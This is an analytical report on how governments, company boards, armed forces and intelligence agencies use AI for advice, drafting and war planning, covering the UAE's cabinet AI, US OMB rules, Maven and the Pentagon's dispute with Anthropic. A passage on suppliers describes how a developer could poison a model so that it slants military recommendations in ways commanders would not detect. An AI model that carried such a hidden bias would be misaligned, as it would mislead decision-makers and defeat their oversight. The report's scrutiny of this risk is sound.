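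In 2025, the Dubai Media Office announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the UAE cabinet from January 2026. The system would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies.

The board part of the plan seems to have gone ahead. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates the system's deployment on federal boards to January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* lists it as an advisory member of government company boards as well. In April 2026 the government added AI to the ministerial council's name. The Dubai Media Office said the council's job was to review policies, legislation and strategies and make recommendations to the cabinet.

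The September announcement does not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System, so it is unclear whether the 32 advisers replaced it in the cabinet or work alongside it. Nearly all of this information comes from the government, and none of it describes a recommendation that the cabinet accepted or rejected. It shows that the UAE has a channel for AI advice, but not how much that advice influences strategy.

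The system may have considerable influence. At the meeting that launched it, the cabinet also approved the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda, new rules for autonomous vehicles and a national policy on ecotourism, among much else. Ministers can hardly study all of that in depth, so they could rely heavily on a short recommendation for each item. The advisers draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", so whoever approves the list can affect every recommendation.

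The cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from agentic AI, meaning AI that can carry out tasks by itself. The announcement does not specify which parts of the work the AI will do. If the software issued a decision that no minister had considered, it would no longer be giving advice. Albania's "AI minister", Diella, is not an adviser, since the government designed it to handle public procurement.

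### Rehearsals and negotiations

Officials also use AI to guess how other people will react. Steerpike's *Civil servants turn to AI ministers to test policy plans*, in the Spectator, reports that British civil servants from the Department for Education, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office have signed up for software that lets them test ideas on AI "clones" of senior politicians. Signing up is weak evidence of regular use. But if a clone wrongly predicts that a minister will hate a proposal, the official may drop it without the minister ever hearing of it.

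Negotiators have similar needs, because they must anticipate the other side's responses. Humanitarian workers often bargain with armed groups or local authorities for access to people who need aid. In *"ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do"* (2024), Ma and colleagues designed AI tools with 32 experienced frontline negotiators. The negotiators found help with setting out the context of a case and exploring options and their risks more useful than a recommended strategy. They tolerated occasional invented facts and biases. Ma and colleagues suggest building such tools around what negotiators already do, including checking information with colleagues.

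This design study shows what negotiators want from such tools, not how often they rely on them in real talks. Their preference for a list of options over a single recommendation makes sense, because an experienced person can add to a list instead of just saying yes or no.

In trade, the most prominent example is only suspected. Observers noticed that the formula behind the US tariffs of April 2025 matched the answers of several chatbots, but AlgorithmWatch calls the link unprovable. Negotiators have good reason to keep such help secret, because a trade ministry that knew which model its counterpart consulted could ask that model the same questions and prepare for the answers.

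### AI in the boardroom

A few boards have given AI systems a formal role. In 2024, International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, appointed a system called Aiden Insight to its board as a non-voting observer. In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, made a system called SKAI a voting member of its board.

An AI observer can only advise, while an AI member's vote counts without any person having to adopt it, although a single vote seldom settles a matter. Both organisations have close ties to governments that want to be known for AI, as do the UAE companies whose boards have an AI advisory member. The appointments may therefore be partly for show, and they are a poor guide to what ordinary companies do.

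Professional firms may be a larger source of AI advice to companies. The Institute for Government cites David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, who said that AI needs only minutes to do 95% of the drafting of an S-1, the form a company files before listing its shares in the United States. The same work used to take six people two weeks. This work is drafting, which lawyers and bankers can check against the company's records.

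The consulting firm McKinsey has its own model, Lilli, which gathers and synthesises information for its consultants. Lilli's director of product said that it saved them up to 30% of their time and made their insights substantially better. McKinsey has an interest in the second claim, which nobody could check the way they could check the hours saved. If the claim is true, boards that have never discussed using AI are already paying for recommendations that a model helped to prepare, though their minutes would probably name only the consultants.

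### When is AI output a "principal basis" for a decision?

US federal policy recognises that AI advice can be risky, but its main safeguards apply to very little of it. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo, known as M-25-21, that sets duties for "high-impact" AI. A use of AI is high-impact if it meets two conditions:

- The AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action.
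- The decision or action has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something the memo lists, such as civil rights, access to housing or employment, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or the government's strategic assets.

An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal where appropriate, and the public and users should be able to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

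Small, temporary pilots are exempt from these rules, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements after a written risk assessment. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the rules, although OMB encourages them to.

OMB also lists 15 areas in which it presumes AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision. They include medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, asylum, government loans, federal hiring and the movement of robots. Most concern individuals or physical safety. The list covers enforcing sanctions and trade restrictions but does not mention deciding whether to impose them. It is not exhaustive, so strategic advice could still qualify as high-impact under the general definition.

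In practice, the words "principal basis" exclude most advice from the high-impact category. According to a footnote, AI that contributes to a decision in one of the listed areas is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for that decision. The memo's definitions do not specify how much weight makes a basis "principal".

Suppose the ministry that pays child benefit were a US agency. If its AI system decided which families no longer qualified, and officials simply acted on the result, the system would almost certainly count as high-impact. If the head of the agency read an AI memo on whether to cut the benefit for everyone, alongside budget figures and staff advice, the memo would probably fall below the threshold. That decision would affect far more families, but the AI's part in it would be harder to isolate.

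In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, published its own reading of the rule. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM says AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted work. OPM accepts that human oversight alone does not exempt a system, but argues that the official's own review supplies a justification for the decision.

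On this reading, an agency can usually let AI assess job applicants, summarise their qualifications and make recommendations without the extra safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the guidance generally positive because it gives agencies clear instructions, but noted that such a tool can strongly affect who gets a job. Agencies had reasoned similarly in their latest lists of AI uses, often concluding that a tool was not high-impact because it did not make the decision directly.

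OPM's argument is reasonable when an official can carry out the review. A recruiter can open an application and see whether the candidate has the required degree. An official reading a strategy memo can check its figures and follow its reasoning, but may have no way to notice an option the model left out. The official would then adopt the recommendation in good faith, and the use would stay below the threshold because a person had reviewed it.

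The risk section of OMB's memo covers AI that "merely informs" a decision, and cases where the people involved do not know how much AI influenced them. These risks count under the memo whether or not a use is high-impact, but the mandatory safeguards apply only to high-impact uses.

Agencies also have to classify their own uses of AI. In September 2026 an inspector general found that the Small Business Administration needed better classifications for its high-impact uses, a board to govern AI and a strategy for generative AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A high-impact system that an agency misclassifies may go without the safeguards.

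European governments rely more on general guidance for this sort of use. The UK's AI Playbook calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to review and validate outputs. German federal guidelines call for traceable results. Switzerland's AI competence network requires officials to be able to justify any decision they base on generative AI. AlgorithmWatch considers this requirement promising but still too vague, and objects that an official who skims a memo and approves it has technically kept a "human in the loop". None of the guidance it reviewed gives officials a good way to detect advice that is accurate but slanted.

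### What registers reveal

Many governments publish lists of their AI systems. Germany has a "marketplace of AI opportunities", Switzerland has a project database, and the UK has algorithmic transparency records. AlgorithmWatch found the lists useful and easy to obtain. They show which tools a government has built or bought, and sometimes how many people use each one.

A register works best for a system with one fixed job, such as detecting plastic in rivers or sorting benefit claims. A general chatbot is harder to describe because the same entry covers an official who corrects a letter and a minister who asks whether to close a hospital. When officials use a chatbot without telling anyone, that use does not appear in the register.

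The US inventory shows how this happens even when agencies follow the rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires a separate entry for many AI uses, but allows agencies to report 20 common ones in bulk, unless they are high-impact. The common uses include:

- generating first drafts of documents and briefings
- summarising the key points of a long report
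- searching for information held by the agency
- unlocking a phone by facial recognition.

An agency whose staff write every policy briefing with a model can therefore report this once, in the same list as the phones. OMB allows this because AI is now part of so much office software that agencies could not list every instance. As a result, the inventory contains the least detail about the uses most likely to turn into advice.

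Individual entries are more informative because agencies must explain what problem the AI should solve and what it produces. For deployed high-impact systems, they must also report on testing, monitoring and appeals. But agencies are not asked which decisions the output informed or how often people followed it. An entry could therefore show that a department has a tool for analysing policy options without showing whether the tool has ever changed a policy.

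Agencies can also withhold entries from the public version on legal grounds, such as the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, but not merely to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

### Asking for the prompts

Freedom-of-information requests can reveal details that registers leave out. In the best-known successful request, New Scientist asked for the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, and the government released seven questions. In one, Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, and in another he asked for a definition of digital inclusion. The question closest to policy advice was why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI.

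A list like this can show what a minister was thinking about, but not what the minister did with the answers. Seven questions are too few to show a pattern, and the government rejected later requests for broader sets of prompts as "vexatious". AlgorithmWatch had found no comparable release in Germany or Switzerland by April 2026, so it had to write its own prompts to test how chatbots respond to officials.

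Its requests about German ministers failed for a different reason. The research ministry gave much the same answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, as the digital ministry had about Wildberger. The Chancellery's reply about Merz was overdue. Only the interview in Die Zeit gave people outside government grounds to doubt the digital ministry's answer. Members of the German parliament from Die Linke have also repeatedly asked about the government's AI, but the government's reply in October 2025 mostly referred them to material it had already published.

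A request can succeed only if the government has kept something to release. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reported in August on new US guidance about what counts as a record. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes one depends on what happens to it afterwards. If an official saves a prompt in an agency system and sends it to colleagues, it is probably a record. A log that one person keeps only to refresh their memory, and that nobody uses to make a decision, is probably a personal file. Text that stays on a company's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, does not necessarily count as something the agency has received.

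An American cabinet secretary who followed Wildberger's routine would spend an hour with a chatbot each morning, then go into a meeting with a clearer view of what to do. If the secretary relied on the conversation to make a decision, that would be a reason under the guidance to treat it as a record. But the secretary might see it as a private aid to thinking, and might not remember which ideas came from the model. Even when AI material is a record, agencies can destroy some of it as "intermediary" once they have produced the next document.

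The National Archives has a reasonable case for not keeping every chatbot log. Agencies do not preserve every rough note an official writes, and much of what people type into a chatbot is no more important. But unlike a rough note, which contains the official's own thinking, a chatbot log may be the only evidence of where an idea came from.

Keeping more logs could also change how officials behave. Dunn reports that staff at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could not use new AI tools because their managers feared embarrassing questions might appear on a screen in Downing Street. The two offices shared a server, although a Cabinet Office source said it could not see the department's data. Officials with similar fears might ask more careful questions on an official system, or ask the awkward ones using a chatbot on their own phones.

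The public inventory does not cover some of the most consequential AI advice. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit an inventory, and other agencies can leave out any AI that is part of a national security system.

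## How do armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for assessment and planning?

There is no public inventory of military and intelligence AI, so outsiders learn about it mainly from officials' speeches, press releases, contractors and anonymous sources. Most of this information concerns the United States, and many of the people who provide it are promoting the systems they describe. They are fairly reliable about which tools exist, but less reliable about how much difference the tools make.

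In *AI and Expertise*, William Martin (a counterintelligence analyst's pen name) describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they cannot do it themselves. A president cannot sit in on another government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so an agency gathers the information and works out what it means. Suppose again that a neighbouring country has moved troops up to the border. Information reaches the president in roughly these steps:

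1. Satellites, informants and intercepted messages produce raw reports.
2. People or software sort the reports and set most of them aside.
3. Someone summarises the rest.
4. Analysts decide what it all means and write "key judgments", the short conclusions at the top of an assessment.
5. Military planners draw up options, which they call courses of action.
6. Staff try out the options in simulations or wargames.
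7. A commander or the president chooses.

AI is now used in every step from the second to the sixth, and its mistakes are easier to find in the early ones. A second photograph can show that image-recognition software has labelled a lorry as a tank, but a model's incorrect assessment that the neighbour is bluffing may go unnoticed until the troops cross the border.

### Sorting and summarising

The Pentagon's main tool for sorting drone video, satellite images, radar and other feeds is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which puts them on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system had 179 sources in 2024 at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target, and people can confirm or reject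 the label.

Analysts need help handling the volume of data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the images the company collects in a day.

Summarising became more important during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, put data scientists on the floor of its operations centre, and they built about 33 apps in two weeks. Vincent (2026) describes two of them in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. One read the State Department cables arriving for the command's political adviser and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as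 those about access to bases or permission to fly over a country. The other let the commander ask each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours and get an answer in about 15 seconds. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing the same briefing.

An officer can check the number of late aircraft in the morning summary against the flight records. Checking whether the tool picked the right cables is harder, because someone would have to read the ones it left out. The tool might leave out a cable about a minister's resignation because it doesn't mention overflight, yet the new minister could close the country's airspace a week later.

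### Drafting key judgments

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the agency also intends to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. These will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

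Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) uses stronger wording, describing a report produced with no human involvement. It says AI coworkers will be on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Neither account gives the report's subject or names a decision that drew on it. An automatic digest of foreign broadcasts and a forecast of an invasion could both count as intelligence reports, but the forecast would matter far more to a president.

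Ellis said the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but that is hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgments. The same evidence may support both "the neighbour will probably invade" and "the neighbour wants to be able to invade", and choosing between them is a large part of an analyst's job. Analysts can rewrite the draft, but experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, give some reason to doubt that they always will.

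Seven months later, Paul Damchik, who advises the US Army's intelligence staff on information management, was much less impressed. He said that vendors and enthusiasts had kept overpromising on automated analysis, which "doesn't exist today". Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, reports that Damchik found AI valuable for research and for searching data, and thought automated target recognition had "really earned its place". He considered analysis partly an art, and thought AI could not yet replace what a human mind contributes to it.

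Ellis and Damchik work for different organisations, and their statements conflict less than they seem to, because a tool can draft an analyst's conclusions without being able to replace the analyst. Damchik offered an expert opinion rather than test results, but it is still a reason to doubt that intelligence agencies have already automated their assessments. It is weaker evidence of how much AI influences strategy, since a mediocre draft can still affect a judgment that a person signs.

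Senior officials still want to move quickly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that without radical change the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

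### Framing the question

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's journal in June 2026 that generative AI affects how analysts frame a problem and which approaches to it they consider. Earlier technologies, such as better sensors, changed the material analysts worked with, but people still did the interpreting. Human colleagues also influence how each other think about a problem, but a model can do so at every stage of every draft, and for many analysts at once.

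In the border crisis, an analyst might ask a model to list possible reasons for the troop movements. The response gives an invasion, a bluff and a military exercise, and the office spends a week weighing the evidence for each. Perhaps the real reason is a power struggle in which one general is trying to keep loyal units away from the capital. The final assessment could be careful and accurate about all three listed reasons, and a reviewer who checked every source would find nothing wrong.

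Pfaff expects several other effects. Model output sounds authoritative, so analysts may give it too much weight. Junior analysts may learn less because they spend less time arguing with their mentors. Models may push everyone towards the most common interpretation, although the profession's standards include dissent. Analysts in a hurry may choose among a model's ideas instead of forming their own.

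She makes five recommendations:

- Separate the AI's contributions from the analyst's, and describe the prompts that produced them.
- Protect dissent, devil's advocacy and the other methods that keep human thinking at the centre of analysis.
- Use several models together with human judgment, so that they do not all lead to the same conclusion.
- Teach analysts about invented facts, bias and overconfidence in AI output.
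- Keep audit logs and review cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

This is an argument about likely effects, not measured ones. It also rests partly on a weak claim, that models cannot generate new knowledge. Pfaff notes that a model will give the same answer if asked, but a model's description of itself is poor evidence, and three months later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The point about framing still holds, because a more capable model would probably have more influence on how people see a problem. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, similarly argues that military AI systems determine which data count and how options reach commanders.

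Not all of the recommendations would help with the missing general. A record of the prompts shows only what the analyst asked, so it would not reveal a possibility that nobody considered. A colleague whose job is to disagree is more likely to bring up the power struggle. So is a second model, unless it was trained on much the same text as the first and leaves out the same things.

### Options for commanders

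Maven began as a tool for finding things and now also recommends what to do about them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a target and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, based on factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike on the same screen. A former Maven technology chief said that language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

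The ranking combines answers that can be checked with answers that cannot. A planner can calculate whether an aircraft has enough fuel, but not whether destroying a bridge today will make the enemy negotiate, even though both answers may appear in the same window.

According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as would have been possible without it. That averages one strike every 86 seconds, but many teams work in parallel, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on each decision. In an earlier series of exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but these figures measure speed and staffing, not whether the strikes were wise.

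Accounts differ on how much of the targeting AI did. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that specialists still drew up the target lists "independent of AI". In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, he said AI advised on timing, given the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. Fortune (2026) reported that AI was helping the military identify potential targets quickly. Both accounts could be true if people approved the lists after software had suggested some of the targets, but only classified records could confirm what happened.

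These accounts concern how to fight the war, and they do not show AI advising the president on whether to start it. Maven may be bringing AI closer to that decision, however, as it spreads into subjects that governments weigh before a war. By September 2026 every US combatant command (the large headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport) was using it. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says the department is adding force readiness, supply chains, budgets and simulation to Maven. The Iran war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock, and a president who hears that missiles will run out in six weeks may well settle for different terms.

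The Marine Corps also made Maven available to all of its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

A separate programme, Thunderforge, is meant for deliberate planning, in which planners normally have to gather information from many sources, compare courses of action and write detailed orders. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced the programme in March 2025, and DefenseScoop (2025) described its purpose as helping planners with language models, simulations and wargames played by AI agents. The requirements director of Indo-Pacific Command, which covers Asia and the Pacific, told Defense One (2025) that the command was preparing that spring to use Thunderforge in the second part of Pacific Sentry, an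 exercise that helps certify units as ready for combat.

It is unclear how much Thunderforge has achieved since then. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* cites results from Indo-Pacific and European Commands, but it is advertising from the company that sells the system. A 36% reduction in planning time also would not show that the plans were better. An automated wargame can compare plans only by using assumptions about how the enemy will respond, so it may repeat a mistake the planners have already made.

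General Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, told DefenseScoop (2026) that AI let his staff generate transport options "faster and sooner" for the head of Strategic Command, which controls the US nuclear arsenal. His counterpart would then use those options in developing a larger plan. A commander may therefore receive advice that depends on AI without consulting any AI system, and the people who wrote the final plan may not know which of its assumptions came from a model.

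Some planning tools are still experiments. In July 2026 U.S. Army researchers tested COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action after officers sketch their intentions on a shared map. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the tool as a testbed and lists questions for future research, including how AI changes the responsibilities of planning staffs. In a 2025 Air Force trial, AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than people did, but some of the plans would not have worked, according to Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*.

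Armed forces can also use planning software for tasks other than strategy and choosing targets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has examined two of these, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and scheduling air sorties. They are good places to start because some errors are obvious, such as a schedule that sends one aircraft to two places at once.

### Millions of users, mostly doing paperwork

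GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for commercial AI tools, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. About 80,000 people in the department were using AI at the time, according to Michael. By the start of September 2026, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). That is roughly half the workforce, which some officials put at 3 million and others at 3.5 million.

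It is less clear how often they use it. In June Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", and The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* repeats that as the number of daily users. But a Pentagon official had earlier told DefenseScoop that the platform had 1.1 million "unique users" to date, a count that includes anyone who has tried it once.

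The number of prompts also suggests lighter use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gives official totals of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May, which is about 44 prompts per user, or about 350,000 a day across the department since the launch. Use may have risen sharply by June, but 1.5 million daily users would have sent at least 1.5 million prompts a day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also told all staff to log in and make AI part of their daily work, so some users may only have been following an order.

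Most of the uses officials describe are administrative, such as writing job descriptions, and the work is unclassified. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would once have taken 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, points out that nobody outside the department knows whether the resulting work is any good. Drafting such a report is administrative, but it can also work as advice, because Congress uses these reports to decide what to fund and a model can affect a budget by what it emphasises.

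Staff have also created more than 100,000 agents for particular tasks. A defence intelligence official told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). Pfaff's proposal for audit logs would be hard to carry out on that scale.

### What a supplier can do to the advice

For more than a year, Anthropic's Claude was the only leading language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Maven's language features depended on it. When the two sides renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon wanted it to allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain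 risk.

A change in a model's advice could be much harder for a customer to notice than a supplier's ban on a particular use. Michael warned on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to give false answers deliberately, Fortune reported. He did not say this had happened, and the risk exists with every supplier. Pilots would soon notice if someone tampered with Maven's fuel estimates, but commanders might never find out if someone made it slightly more likely to rank an air strike above a blockade, because they would see the results only of the option they chose. Ordinary training decisions could unintentionally have the same effect.

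In August a federal judge ruled unlawful one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

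The dispute also showed how much the armed forces had come to depend on one model, and how little they knew about that dependence. Pentagon leaders had to ask the commands how much they used Anthropic's products (Defense One, 2026). Indo-Pacific Command was among the heaviest users. Its requirements director, Bob Stephenson, says in Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026) that the command had begun planning the previous September to become "model-neutral" and was now moving faster.

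Replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times (2026) reported that a contractor would also have to rebuild parts of its software product, and that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows.

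The military must also establish that a replacement model works as expected. For image recognition, testers can run the old and new models on the same labelled photographs and count the errors. For courses of action, they can see that the new model recommends a blockade where the old one recommended an air strike, but they have no set of correct answers to check either recommendation against.

Michael has promised that the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model, and Ellis said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. Having several suppliers protects an agency if it loses one. It protects against hidden bias in one model's advice only if staff put the same question to more than one model and take the differences seriously.

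### Do the rules on autonomous weapons apply?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, but it doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons.

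A program that drafts a war plan or advises a president to send an ultimatum is therefore outside the directive, even if a great deal depends on the advice. Maven is closer to the boundary, because a user can go from an AI detection to ordering a strike without leaving the software. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and give commanders options "within seconds". The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* places the system on the advisory side of the boundary, stating that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

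Military commanders make a similar distinction. Stephenson said that the head of Indo-Pacific Command requires "human agency" in offensive weapons but allows more latitude for automatic defences against incoming fire. Anthropic's disputed ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover advice either, and Claude was already part of Maven when the company refused to drop the ban.

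## How far does AI advice change what people decide?

The Pentagon can count the people who log in to its AI platform, but it cannot tell from log-ins whether the AI changed anyone's decision. Suppose a government makes 1,000 equally important decisions in a year and officials consult an AI system on 400 of them. In 5% of those cases, or 20 decisions, the advice changes their choice. AI use is then 40%, but AI's strategic influence, measured as the share of all decisions it changed, is only 2%. If officials had consulted AI on just 50 decisions and changed their choice in 20 of them, use would have been 5% and influence still 2%.

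Some decisions matter more than others, so the effect of the 2% could be trivial or enormous. If one of the 20 changed decisions is whether to send an ultimatum to a neighbouring country, it may matter more than the other 999 decisions combined. The figure also doesn't measure whether the changes were improvements.

Researchers usually measure influence by asking people for a choice, showing them advice and asking again. This misses any influence that came before the first choice. Suppose that in 300 of the 1,000 decisions, an official uses a model to draw up the minister's shortlist, and in 10% of those cases the shortlist omits the option she would have picked. That changes 30 more decisions, but a before-and-after count still gives 2% because the minister never changes her mind. The true figure is 5% if these 30 decisions do not overlap with those already counted. If the official never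 mentions the model, the 30 decisions may not even be counted as AI use.

In a small test, AlgorithmWatch asked models for evidence-based policy briefings and varied the politician each briefing was for. In one case, replacing a politician from Germany's centre-left SPD with one from the centre-right CDU reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. This did not happen every time, but when it does, each politician sees only one version and has no reason to think there was another.

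### Friend or enemy?

Most experiments on AI advice study much smaller decisions than strategic ones, because researchers need many people to make the same choice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested or was still in training.

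People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, so about half of them should have contradicted the person's first answer. If nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, people changed their answers in almost half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

The effect of AI advice depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least background in it changed their answers about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. However, these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are a better measure of influence than of automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, which is barely better than guessing, and someone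 who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Counting only rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores, the estimated rates were about 18% and 8%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public sample responded almost equally to both.

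Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. The difference could also come from timing, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, or from who chose to respond, since fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey. Even so, the result counts against the idea that soldiers simply do what a machine recommends.

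### Ignoring good advice

People can also reject a machine's advice when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Both relying too much on machines and wrongly rejecting their advice have led to deaths. In 2003, three people died in two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries, partly because an automated system made a mistake and crews habitually relied on its settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

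Kahn and colleagues report that both the cadets and the public in the aircraft experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. The analysis of the public sample covers 1,592 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which people received any AI advice. Only about half of that advice should have contradicted the person's first answer.

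An experiment with caseworkers gives clearer evidence. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help poor households apply for food assistance and other benefits, and had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food assistance rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Specialist auditors had confirmed the correct answers.

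Caseworkers who had no help answered 49% of the questions correctly. The others saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were correct. When the chatbot was right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers averaged 76%, a gain of 27 percentage points. Copying every suggestion would have given them at least 96%, so they got only a little over half of the available improvement. On the hardest questions, a chatbot that was always right raised their score from 22% to 65%, so they still answered about a third of these questions wrong after seeing the correct answer.

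An incorrect suggestion also cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds on the easiest questions, where unaided caseworkers did best. The caseworkers were using their own judgement, but they could not reliably tell right suggestions from wrong ones. As the chatbot became more accurate, further improvements helped them less, and Gosciak and colleagues found that the caseworkers' scores began to lag behind the chatbot's when its accuracy reached about 80%. A real chatbot built for this work scored 85% on the full set of questions.

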